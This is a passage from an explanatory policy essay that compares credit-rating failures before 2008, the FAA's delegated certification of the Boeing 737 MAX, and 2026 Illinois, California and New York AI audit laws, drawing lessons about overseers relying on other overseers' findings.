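where ρ is the default correlation: 0 for unrelated bonds and 1 for bonds that always default together. Suppose an agency assumes that ρ is 0 when it is really 0.2. The senior slice will fail 2.8% of the time, nearly three times as often as the agency believes. If ρ is 1, the slice is no safer than either bond. (Overseers make the same mistake if they treat tests with a common blind spot as independent.) The average loss on the pool stays the same whatever the correlation, so an agency could estimate each bond's risk perfectly and still be wrong about the senior slice.

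Real pools were larger. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds in which the senior slice lost money only after the pool had lost 12% of its value. That slice earned an AAA rating when the default correlation was 0.2, but only A+ when it was 0.4. By Fitch's estimates, an A+ corporate bond is almost nine times as likely as an AAA one to default within ten years.

Banks also built new pools out of the weaker slices of old ones. In the two-bond example, each junior slice has a 19% chance of failing. If a bank pools the junior slices from two separate pairs of bonds, the new senior slice fails only when both junior slices fail. That happens 3.6% of the time if the two pairs are unrelated, but 19% if the same recession causes both to fail. In the simulation, the middle slice of such a pool fell from AAA to B+, well below investment grade, when the correlation within the original pools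 rose from 0.2 to 0.4.

### What the agencies assumed about house prices

In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch what drove its ratings during a conference call about subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and house prices that rose by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. It said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. If they fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, the model would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA slices.

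Falling prices affect most borrowers in a pool at once, so this assumption made both the default rate and the correlation look too low. The pools were also less varied than they seemed. According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), about 75% of the second-round securities it studied consisted of mortgages from 2005 and 2006. A second agency's opinion might not have helped, because the standard software from all three agencies used versions of the same statistical model.

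Any bank regulator could have asked First Pacific's question without its own model. But Coval and colleagues observe that the regulators who tied capital to ratings apparently shared the agencies' misunderstanding. In 2005 a committee of central bankers found "no fundamental differences" between how agencies rated these securities and how they rated traditional bonds.

Buyers did not look closely either. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, that he would not have paid special attention to a top-rated mortgage holding, even one worth billions of dollars. Some institutions checked samples of the loans they were buying to repackage and knew that many broke the lenders' own standards. The Commission found that these institutions sold the securities anyway and did not disclose the substandard loans in the prospectuses the Commission reviewed.

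### How many of the ratings failed

Moody's gave its top rating to 42,625 residential mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007, including 9,029 in 2006, the Commission's chairman said in remarks reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The 2006 total came to more than 30 every working day. The Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Second-round securities did especially badly. Merrill Lynch sold 30 AAA slices of them in 2007, and 27 had fallen below investment grade by the following summer.

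A downgrade does not necessarily mean a loss, however. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises a study by the economists Ospina and Uhlig of mortgage securities issued without government backing. Losses up to December 2013 totalled less than $350 billion, about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, and AAA-rated subprime securities did well compared with other parts of the market. Ospina and Uhlig therefore doubt that bad ratings were a major cause of the crisis.

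Their finding fits the simulation, in which doubling the default rate made the senior slice of an ordinary pool lose its AAA rating but reduced its expected payment by only 0.01%. But the study covers only the mortgage securities, not the second-round pools that banks made from the weaker slices, where small mistakes did the most damage. The average also includes years in which the market recovered, but a bank forced to sell in 2008 had to take whatever price it could get.

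### Payment by issuers, and shopping for a rating

From 2002 to 2007 the three agencies' combined revenue doubled to more than $6 billion a year, mostly from rating complex securities, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The issuers of the securities paid for the ratings. In an internal message that the SEC later published, an analyst complained that her agency's model missed half of one deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Fitch also published its model as a spreadsheet, so a bank could adjust a pool of assets until the top slice just qualified for AAA.

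The economists Cole and Cooley think criticism of issuers paying for ratings is overdone. According to NYU Stern, where Cooley teaches, they argue that agencies have strong reasons to issue well-informed ratings and that those ratings have value regardless of who pays. They are more worried about regulators' reliance on ratings. Issuers had paid for corporate ratings for decades without a comparable disaster, but an issuer that can choose among several agencies can get a misleading rating even if all the agencies are honest.

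Suppose that each of three agencies, working independently, would rate a bad security too generously one time in five. If the issuer needed a good rating from all three, a bad security would pass 1 time in 125. If it can ask all three and publish only the best rating, the security passes whenever at least one agency is wrong:

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.49.

With only one agency to ask, the chance would have been 0.2. Adding two more honest agencies has therefore more than doubled the danger.

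*Credit Rating Crisis* has some evidence of ratings shopping. Slices with only one agency's rating were more likely to be downgraded later, and those with only an S&P rating did worse than those with only a Moody's or only a Fitch rating. Shopping would produce this pattern, but securities with a single rating may also have differed in other ways.

An AI developer could shop in the same way by hiring three red teams in private and publishing the mildest report. An overseer could prevent this by requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissioned, including any it stopped early, or by assigning the evaluator. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final law told the SEC to study the idea first.

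### When a rating becomes a permit

Once a rule depends on a rating, the rating is worth money even to someone who does not believe it. Partnoy, an American law professor, calls this a "regulatory license". Suppose a bank must hold $4 million of capital against $100 million of ordinary investment-grade bonds. Coval and colleagues write that AAA securities needed only half as much capital under the Basel rules. The AAA label would therefore free $2 million. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the label saves it $160,000 a year, even if its own analysts think the AAA bonds are no safer than the others. If a fund may buy only highly rated securities, the rating determines whether it can buy a bond at all.

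When regulations require credit ratings, an agency loses less by being wrong than it would if it sold only information, because investors who stop trusting its ratings still need them until regulators change the rules. AI laws could have the same effect. If several governments allowed developers to deploy any model that a listed evaluator had cleared, developers would pay for the clearance even if they thought the tests were worthless, and strict evaluators would probably lose business to lenient ones.

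Rules based on ratings also make many institutions act at the same moment. By Fitch's estimates, a BBB− corporate bond has a 7.3% chance of defaulting within ten years, and a BB+ bond, one step lower, has a 10.2% chance. The difference is modest, but many rules draw a line between the two grades. When an agency downgrades a bond across that line, banks, insurers and funds may all have to sell it or find more capital in the same week, which pushes the price down further. The Financial Stability Board (2010), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, calls these "cliff effects". It also says that regulators' "seal of approval" for ratings weakened institutions' own ability to judge credit.

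### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. According to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 2B*, every federal agency had a year to find the credit ratings in its regulations, and then had to replace them with a standard of creditworthiness that it considered appropriate. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010), which G20 leaders endorsed that November, have a similar aim. The principles set broad objectives and leave the details to national authorities.

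Removing the ratings took much longer than a year. The SEC took them out of its financial rules for securities firms (SEC, 2014) and its rule for money-market funds (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Strips Credit Ratings From Money Market Rule*, 2015). In June 2023, nearly 13 years after the law, it was still replacing ratings, this time in its rules against manipulating the market during a securities offering. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, explained that the new standard relies on credit risk models.

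Regulators replaced ratings in different ways. A money-market fund's board must now decide for itself that each investment carries minimal credit risk. Orrick's *Section 939A* reports that the regulator of national banks proposed a new standard of credit quality, with guidance on the checks a bank should make before it buys. For slices of loan pools, American bank regulators replaced ratings with a formula based on how many loans are behind on payments and how much loss the slices below would absorb. Issuers can no longer choose who assesses the risk, but every bank now shares the formula's assumptions. State regulators oversee American insurers, so section 939A does not apply, but these regulators also stopped using ratings for mortgage securities. They instead bought loss estimates from the investment managers PIMCO and later BlackRock. The regulators, not the issuers, chose these firms,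 though both firms also invest in such securities.

Other countries have changed less. The law firm Chapman and Cutler notes that external ratings are still important in the Basel standards. In a later progress report, the Financial Stability Board urged authorities to reduce their reliance on ratings faster, but alternatives were hard to find, according to Investment Executive.

Little evidence shows whether the substitutes measure risk better than the ratings did. Regulators could compare banks' own assessments of bonds with the agencies' ratings of the same bonds, then count the defaults after a recession. But this comparison would not show how many banks had copied the rating and recorded it as their own view.

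### What the reforms may have thrown away

The agencies were much better at rating ordinary companies, which they had done for about a century. Fitch estimated from past defaults that the chance of default within ten years was 0.19% for AAA corporate bonds, 3.7% for BBB and 28% for B, with the risk rising at every step in between. These are the agency's own figures from before the crisis, and some ratings were badly wrong. Lehman Brothers still had an A rating from S&P when it collapsed. But rating one company doesn't require an estimate of correlation, and Coval and colleagues find that errors too small to matter in that rating can be disastrous in a second-round pool.

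Perhaps the regulators' worst mistake was to let their acceptance of ratings for corporate bonds carry over to mortgage pools. They could have kept accepting ratings for bonds but refused them for mortgage pools until somebody had tested the rating method through a fall in house prices. AI overseers could make a similar mistake if they approved an evaluator for its work on chatbots and then accepted its results on agents that run for days without supervision.

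Small institutions have a further reason to want ratings. Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance* describes section 939A as an order to institutions to rely on themselves, but a bank with 30 employees cannot model a pool of several thousand mortgages. It will probably buy a model from a vendor, copy a larger bank or stick to government bonds. If thousands of small banks use the same two or three vendors, they will again depend on a few private opinions, and their regulator may know less about the vendors than it did about the agencies. It might be better to let small banks use ratings for familiar kinds of bond, while the regulator re-examines a sample each year and withdraws permission for any kind that the agencies rate inaccurately.

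## The Boeing 737 MAX: regulators relying on a regulator that relied on the maker

Boeing's own employees did much of the approval work behind the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX, acting on behalf of the government agency that issued it. A regulator that accepts an American aircraft certificate can therefore be relying partly on the manufacturer's work, even though a government certificate sounds much safer than a credit rating. A bank regulator that relied on a credit rating at least knew that a private company had written it.

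Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. Each time, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. Boeing had assessed the safety of MCAS while designing the aircraft. It later made MCAS much more powerful, and investigators found no sign that anyone had redone the assessment.

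Much of the technical evidence is in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from two American agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) adds many of Boeing's internal emails. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsher than the review on both Boeing and the regulator.

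### The chain from Boeing to foreign airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. The law lets it delegate parts of this work, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Under the current system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of employees who check designs and sign approvals on the agency's behalf. Boeing employs and pays the delegates in its unit, which a financial auditor would regard as a serious threat to their objectivity.

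In principle, the FAA delegates familiar, low-risk work and keeps anything new or critical to safety. On the MAX, it initially let Boeing accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how the company would show it met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or 87%. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and could assign two technical staff to each Boeing programme.

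The FAA also relied on its own past work. It had first certified the 737 in 1967, and its rules for modified aircraft required it to review only the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed these rules, but that the rules dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Foreign authorities normally validate an FAA certificate instead of repeating the whole review. They accept most of the FAA's findings and examine selected matters themselves, such as unusual features or points on which their own rules differ. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the engineers to do this well, but a small authority may have to accept nearly all of the findings without checking them. In this case of cascaded reliance, an airline in Indonesia relied on the Indonesian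 authority, which relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing's delegates.

### What MCAS did, and how it grew

According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and MCAS was meant to keep its handling consistent with theirs. In some manoeuvres the nose could rise too easily, so MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

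The MCAS software activated based on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight. An earlier version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker used two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

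Boeing first designed the MAX version of MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

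4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. In ten seconds it would reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees. Under the old limit, the movement would have stopped at 0.6 degrees, however long the pilots took.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four seconds. The guidance allows one second to recognise a problem and three to react, and the three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Unlike airline crews, test pilots know which failure is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected.

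Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would fully undo each movement before the next. But if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots undo only 2, the stabilizer is 2 degrees from where it started after four rounds. MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian flight and more than 20 times on the Indonesian one.

### Revision C and Revision E

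Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed version of MCAS. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C, and Boeing had not updated the certification plans.

Boeing reasoned that adding low speeds required no new assessment because high-speed flight was the critical case. This reasoning has some basis, since moving the stabilizer has a stronger effect when an aircraft is flying fast. But a slow aircraft soon gains speed once its nose is down.

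The FAA had intended to approve two of the main safety documents itself. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA accepted the one on the stabilizer in December 2016 and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. Two months later it certified the aircraft. According to the joint review, more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

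*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A draft FAA review after that crash identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. A compliance audit in 2017 might well have found no breach either.

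Having a second team redo the assessment would not have helped much either, because they would only have reassessed the weaker Revision C software. Somebody needed to ask which revision the assessment covered and which one the aircraft would fly with. Asking takes a minute, but the answer is useful only if a competent person then reads the changes between the two.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes were significant. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because the company's tanker already had it. Some members of the joint review recommended that manufacturers give the FAA a full list of proposed changes, however trivial. This would create a lot of paperwork, but the FAA could then disagree with the manufacturer about which changes matter. AI overseers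 need a similar list, since developers often update models after testing.

### Where the warnings stopped

The earliest warning was about pilots' reaction time. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and judged the result "catastrophic", which in FAA terms means a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegates, who acted for the FAA, worked on or received them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of these delegates had told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

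The same thing happened with the sensor. In December 2015 a delegate asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation and concluded that crews could manage. Boeing's engineers had therefore foreseen much of what happened in both crashes, but nobody outside the company checked their reasons for dismissing it.

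Delegates also had reasons to keep quiet. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of them reported undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says delegates first had to try to settle difficult questions inside Boeing's unit. They could contact FAA engineers directly on some technical matters, but then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

The FAA received at least some information about the increase in MCAS's power. Boeing says it repeatedly told American and foreign regulators that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff watched the expanded version during flight tests. The joint review also describes the FAA as "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But the information reached disconnected groups in pieces, and the formal documents did not give technical staff the key details. The FAA also normally received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, while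 important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

At 8:00 on 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful MCAS. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. Airline pilots around the world then flew the MAX with manuals that did not explain MCAS.

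Some of the confusion was deliberate. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and to make their presentation to EASA consistent with that. A delegate approved the plan. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS but objects to how Boeing described it.

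The description of MCAS probably mattered. During certification, the FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers, which record and settle questions about particular features, but none was specifically about MCAS. According to the joint review, such a paper would likely have exposed the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the plane's nose.

### What foreign authorities had to go on

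Before the crashes, EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing kept that analysis as an internal document, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The analysis covered only Revision C, so it would not have described the stronger MCAS, but an EASA engineer who saw the revision letter might have asked about later revisions.

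When foreign authorities validated the MAX, they also accepted American assumptions about pilots. American airlines generally require 1,500 hours of flying experience, whereas some other countries let co-pilots start with only a commercial licence. Boeing expected MAX pilots to have flown the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737. The co-pilot in the Ethiopian crash had 207 hours on 737s. But inexperience does not explain the Indonesian crash well, because both pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. A foreign authority could have accepted all of Boeing's engineering data and still asked whether its own pilots would react in four seconds.

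After the first crash, foreign authorities relied on the FAA to judge the remaining risk. On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued emergency instructions telling pilots how to respond to the symptoms, but did not mention MCAS. Other authorities grounded the aircraft within three days of the second crash, and the FAA was the last to do so. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint review's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-held position as the leading aviation authority.

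### How far the defence of delegation goes

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the results have been very good. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's 2019 covering letter put the five-year world average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In more than ten years, one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline. Manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better than any official can, and the FAA could not quickly hire 1,500 people to replace Boeing's unit. The joint review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, as long as the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly. The DOT Special Committee (2020), a group of outside experts, also supported delegation.

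This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks a manufacturer's employees should never approve its designs, because having the FAA's 24 engineers check seat fittings would make little sense. It is weaker against the criticism that the FAA delegated safety documents it had meant to review itself. A shortage of staff explains that decision, but it is also a reason to save the few engineers for novel, dangerous features such as MCAS.

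The safety record is an even weaker answer to the complaint about communication. The system usually worked, but the record includes many designs that were simpler or changed less during certification. Nor does it show that delegates who learned of a catastrophic test result were right to keep it within Boeing. The joint review asked whether a process built around compliance with rules was still adequate for complex, automated aircraft.

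### What changed after the crashes

The FAA approved the MAX's return to service on 18 November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. This time the FAA itself made the compliance findings on the design changes, according to HSToday, and required Boeing to document how the changes affected the speed trim system. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power as separate safety issues. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it.

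The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced even the new FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Repeating a test gives an overseer little extra assurance if the company being examined can coach the people taking it.

European and Canadian authorities did their own reviews and test flights before letting the aircraft return in January 2021, and EASA's review went well beyond MCAS. Unlike the FAA, both authorities gave pilots a way to silence the stick shaker, a loud stall warning that a faulty sensor can set off. The extra reviews therefore led to different safety procedures and delayed the aircraft's return by about two months. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency would examine American projects more independently in future, though validation remains the normal route.

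Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the act, the FAA cannot delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command, and must report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. These requirements would have covered MCAS, but the manufacturer still makes the first judgment about whether a change is material, and Boeing got that judgment wrong in 2016.

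Putting the reforms into practice took longer. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's delegates or have enough engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chairman, Peter DeFazio, urged the FAA to implement the act without delay. Three years later, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect delegates from retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay decisions.

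The FAA has nevertheless continued to delegate to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's authority for another three years. That September it let Boeing resume signing the final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The FAA can compare the defects found in its weeks with those found in Boeing's, although Boeing knows in advance which weeks it will sign.

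## AI laws that let one audit count for another

Foreign aviation authorities have settled procedures for accepting most of the FAA's findings. AI regulators have hardly any such procedures, but recent laws in Illinois, California, New York and the European Union contain clauses that could create them. Illinois will accept a federal audit in place of its own if the federal government ever requires one. California wants auditors to be able to use the same report for more than one purpose, and the European Union may let certifiers in other countries apply its rules. The American clauses mostly concern compliance audits and incident reports, so even if they work perfectly, they will save a developer from a second inspection of its paperwork but not from a second test of its model.

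### What Illinois requires from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026 as SB 315, places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied.

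Under section 10(d), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

These rules cover competence and objectivity, both of which ISA 610 also requires, but their safeguards for objectivity are limited. The developer still picks its auditor, as PIP did. No specific rule stops an auditor from examining a framework it helped write, although the Act's requirement that audits follow generally accepted auditing standards would probably prevent this.

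The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and the kind of information they reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor.

The words "substantially" and "material" let an Illinois auditor leave out failures it considers minor, which a service auditor may not do. Suppose an AI developer promised to run its biological tests on every new version of a model, but skipped one version out of 40 because the change seemed small. An Illinois auditor could reasonably leave this out, but a regulator considering a hospital product built on the untested version would want to know about it.

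The Act does not specify what period an audit must cover. The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an audit early in 2028 might cover only a few weeks of conduct. Another overseer should first check which dates the audit covers.

### What a second overseer could repeat

The auditor is entitled to see everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, and require it to read them on the developer's premises. These limits are justified because a file explaining how to get round a model's safeguards could do real damage if it leaked from an auditor's laptop. However, they may leave the auditor with almost no working papers.

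Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. If either asks to see the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. The Act doesn't require anyone to send auditors' working papers to the state, but it exempts any that the state receives from public-records requests.

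How much of the auditor's work another overseer could repeat depends on the finding. Anyone can check online whether the developer published a change to its framework within the required 30 days. To check whether the developer tested each model before release, an overseer would need the test logs, which the Act makes available only to the auditor. If the auditor concluded from an interview that the head of safety really could stop a release, an overseer could interview the same person again, but there might be no notes from the first interview to compare with the new answers.

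An overseer with its own legal power to demand documents is better placed. The report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so the overseer would at least know what to ask for.

The restrictions may also conflict with the auditing standards the Act invokes, since accountants must normally keep enough records to support their conclusions. An auditor forbidden to take notes might have to refuse the work. A developer could instead keep the auditor's file sealed on its own premises, while the auditor kept a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal any later change. The Act allows this arrangement but does not require it.

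### When a federal audit would replace the Illinois one

Section 17 of the Illinois Act provides for deemed compliance, a rule that meeting one set of requirements counts as meeting another. The state agency must designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that can stand in for the Act. To qualify, a federal regime must have rules on reporting serious incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. It must aim to reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. It must also require independent third-party audits, with requirements equivalent to the state's or stricter.

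A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to the agency. Until it withdraws the declaration, it counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If it fails to meet them, it also breaks Illinois law. This would matter most for federal guidance, which companies can usually ignore but which would become a legal duty in Illinois for a developer that opted in.

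The clause sensibly requires the state to compare the two sets of rules before it accepts the federal one. But the Illinois audit covers compliance with section 10, including whether the developer followed its whole framework, while the federal audit must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of incidents. A federal audit might meet that requirement without examining, for example, how the company protects an unreleased model from theft. The agency could refuse to designate such a regime because it was not equivalent. However, an audit that closely examined the risk assessment itself might be more useful to other overseers than a check on whether the company kept its promises.

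The state could also know less. A federal regime can qualify even if it does not require developers to report incidents to Illinois, and section 17 does not require anyone to send Illinois the federal audit report. The attorney general might therefore never learn that a developer had failed a federal requirement, even if that failure gave the attorney general a case against the developer. Illinois would be relying on a federal agency that relied on an auditor, who relied partly on documents written by the developer.

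The penalties are modest. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. The Act's list of finable conduct includes skipping the state audit but not failing to comply with a designated federal regime, so a court might have to decide which violations of the federal regime carry a fine.

Illinois has had little to designate, because as of early December 2026 no federal statute required the audits that section 17 calls for. Bills on advanced AI were pending in Congress, but none had passed. A federal programme that tested models without requiring outside audits of developers would not qualify, even if its results revealed more about the danger than an audit would. It is also unclear whether federal inspectors working inside a company would count as independent third parties.

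### The narrower clauses in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also have clauses that let developers comply by following federal rules, but these clauses cover only incident reporting and don't mention audits. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the California clause. The New York clause is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the law firm Cooley calls it "federal reciprocity" in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

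| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state have to designate a federal regime? | No, but it may | No, but it may | Yes |
| Must the federal regime require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Which state duties can federal compliance satisfy? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Does the state get copies of federal incident reports? | Not required | Yes, at the same time as federal authorities | Not required |
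| Usual deadline for reporting an incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The deadlines affect what each state can accept. Suppose a federal rule gave developers seven days to report an incident. California could designate it, because seven days is stricter than the state's own 15-day limit. New York and Illinois probably could not, because seven days is more than twice their limit. A developer would then report once for the federal government and California, and again for the other two states. South Korea's device regulator had a similar problem before it aligned its deadlines with those of the shared audit.

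Overseers elsewhere should adopt New York's rule on sending the state copies of reports. Sending an extra copy is almost no work for a developer, and it lets the state read the evidence and notice if federal officials don't act on it. The rule would be even more valuable if it applied to audits.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's clause is older, but it is unclear whether the state has designated anything under it. Without a statute from Congress, either state would have to find a suitable federal regulation or guidance document.

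Officials in New York may find the Illinois audit useful even though no clause requires them to accept it. Both states require a developer's framework to cover the same ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased models. A New York official could use the published Illinois report to decide what to examine more closely. But Illinois requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A vague framework could therefore pass the Illinois audit and still violate New York law.

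### California's clause on reusing reports

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but their pay cannot depend on their findings, and they must not depend on those companies for operations or management.

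Section 8898.1(g) requires the agency to align its procedures and criteria with existing professional and regulatory audit standards. Subdivision (h) requires it to minimise duplicate work, for instance by allowing reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" to count in California if they also satisfy the section's requirements. Both duties apply only "to the extent practicable".

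California's approach is narrower than the Illinois clause. Illinois would accept compliance with someone else's rules in place of its own, while California would accept a document written for another purpose only if it meets California's own requirements. This protects the state well and saves the auditor from writing the same thing twice.

It may also save less than it seems to, because the section that (h) refers to is about choosing auditors, and under section 8898.4 the chapter does not require any developer to undergo an audit. The clearest use of (h) is therefore in an auditor's application. A firm that had just passed an outside review of its quality controls might submit that review instead of paying for another. It is uncertain whether (h) would ever let a developer's Illinois audit count for anything in California.

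Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but not on what they found. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them that take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor record-keeping. An overseer in another state could learn a good deal about whether to trust an auditor, but nothing about a particular model.

### What an audit is worth in court

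A court hearing a claim for damages is also an overseer, since it must reach its own judgment about a developer. Under Section 8898.4(b), which covers lawsuits over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The bill began with a much stronger rule. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

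Suppose criminals use an AI model to empty people's bank accounts, and the victims sue the developer. Under the original bill, the developer could have shown the court its certificate, and the victims would have had to prove carelessness, probably without access to the certifier's files. Under the final law, the developer can still present an audit, but the court weighs it with the other evidence. If the auditor didn't examine the risk of fraud, the victims can point that out, and the audit may count for very little.

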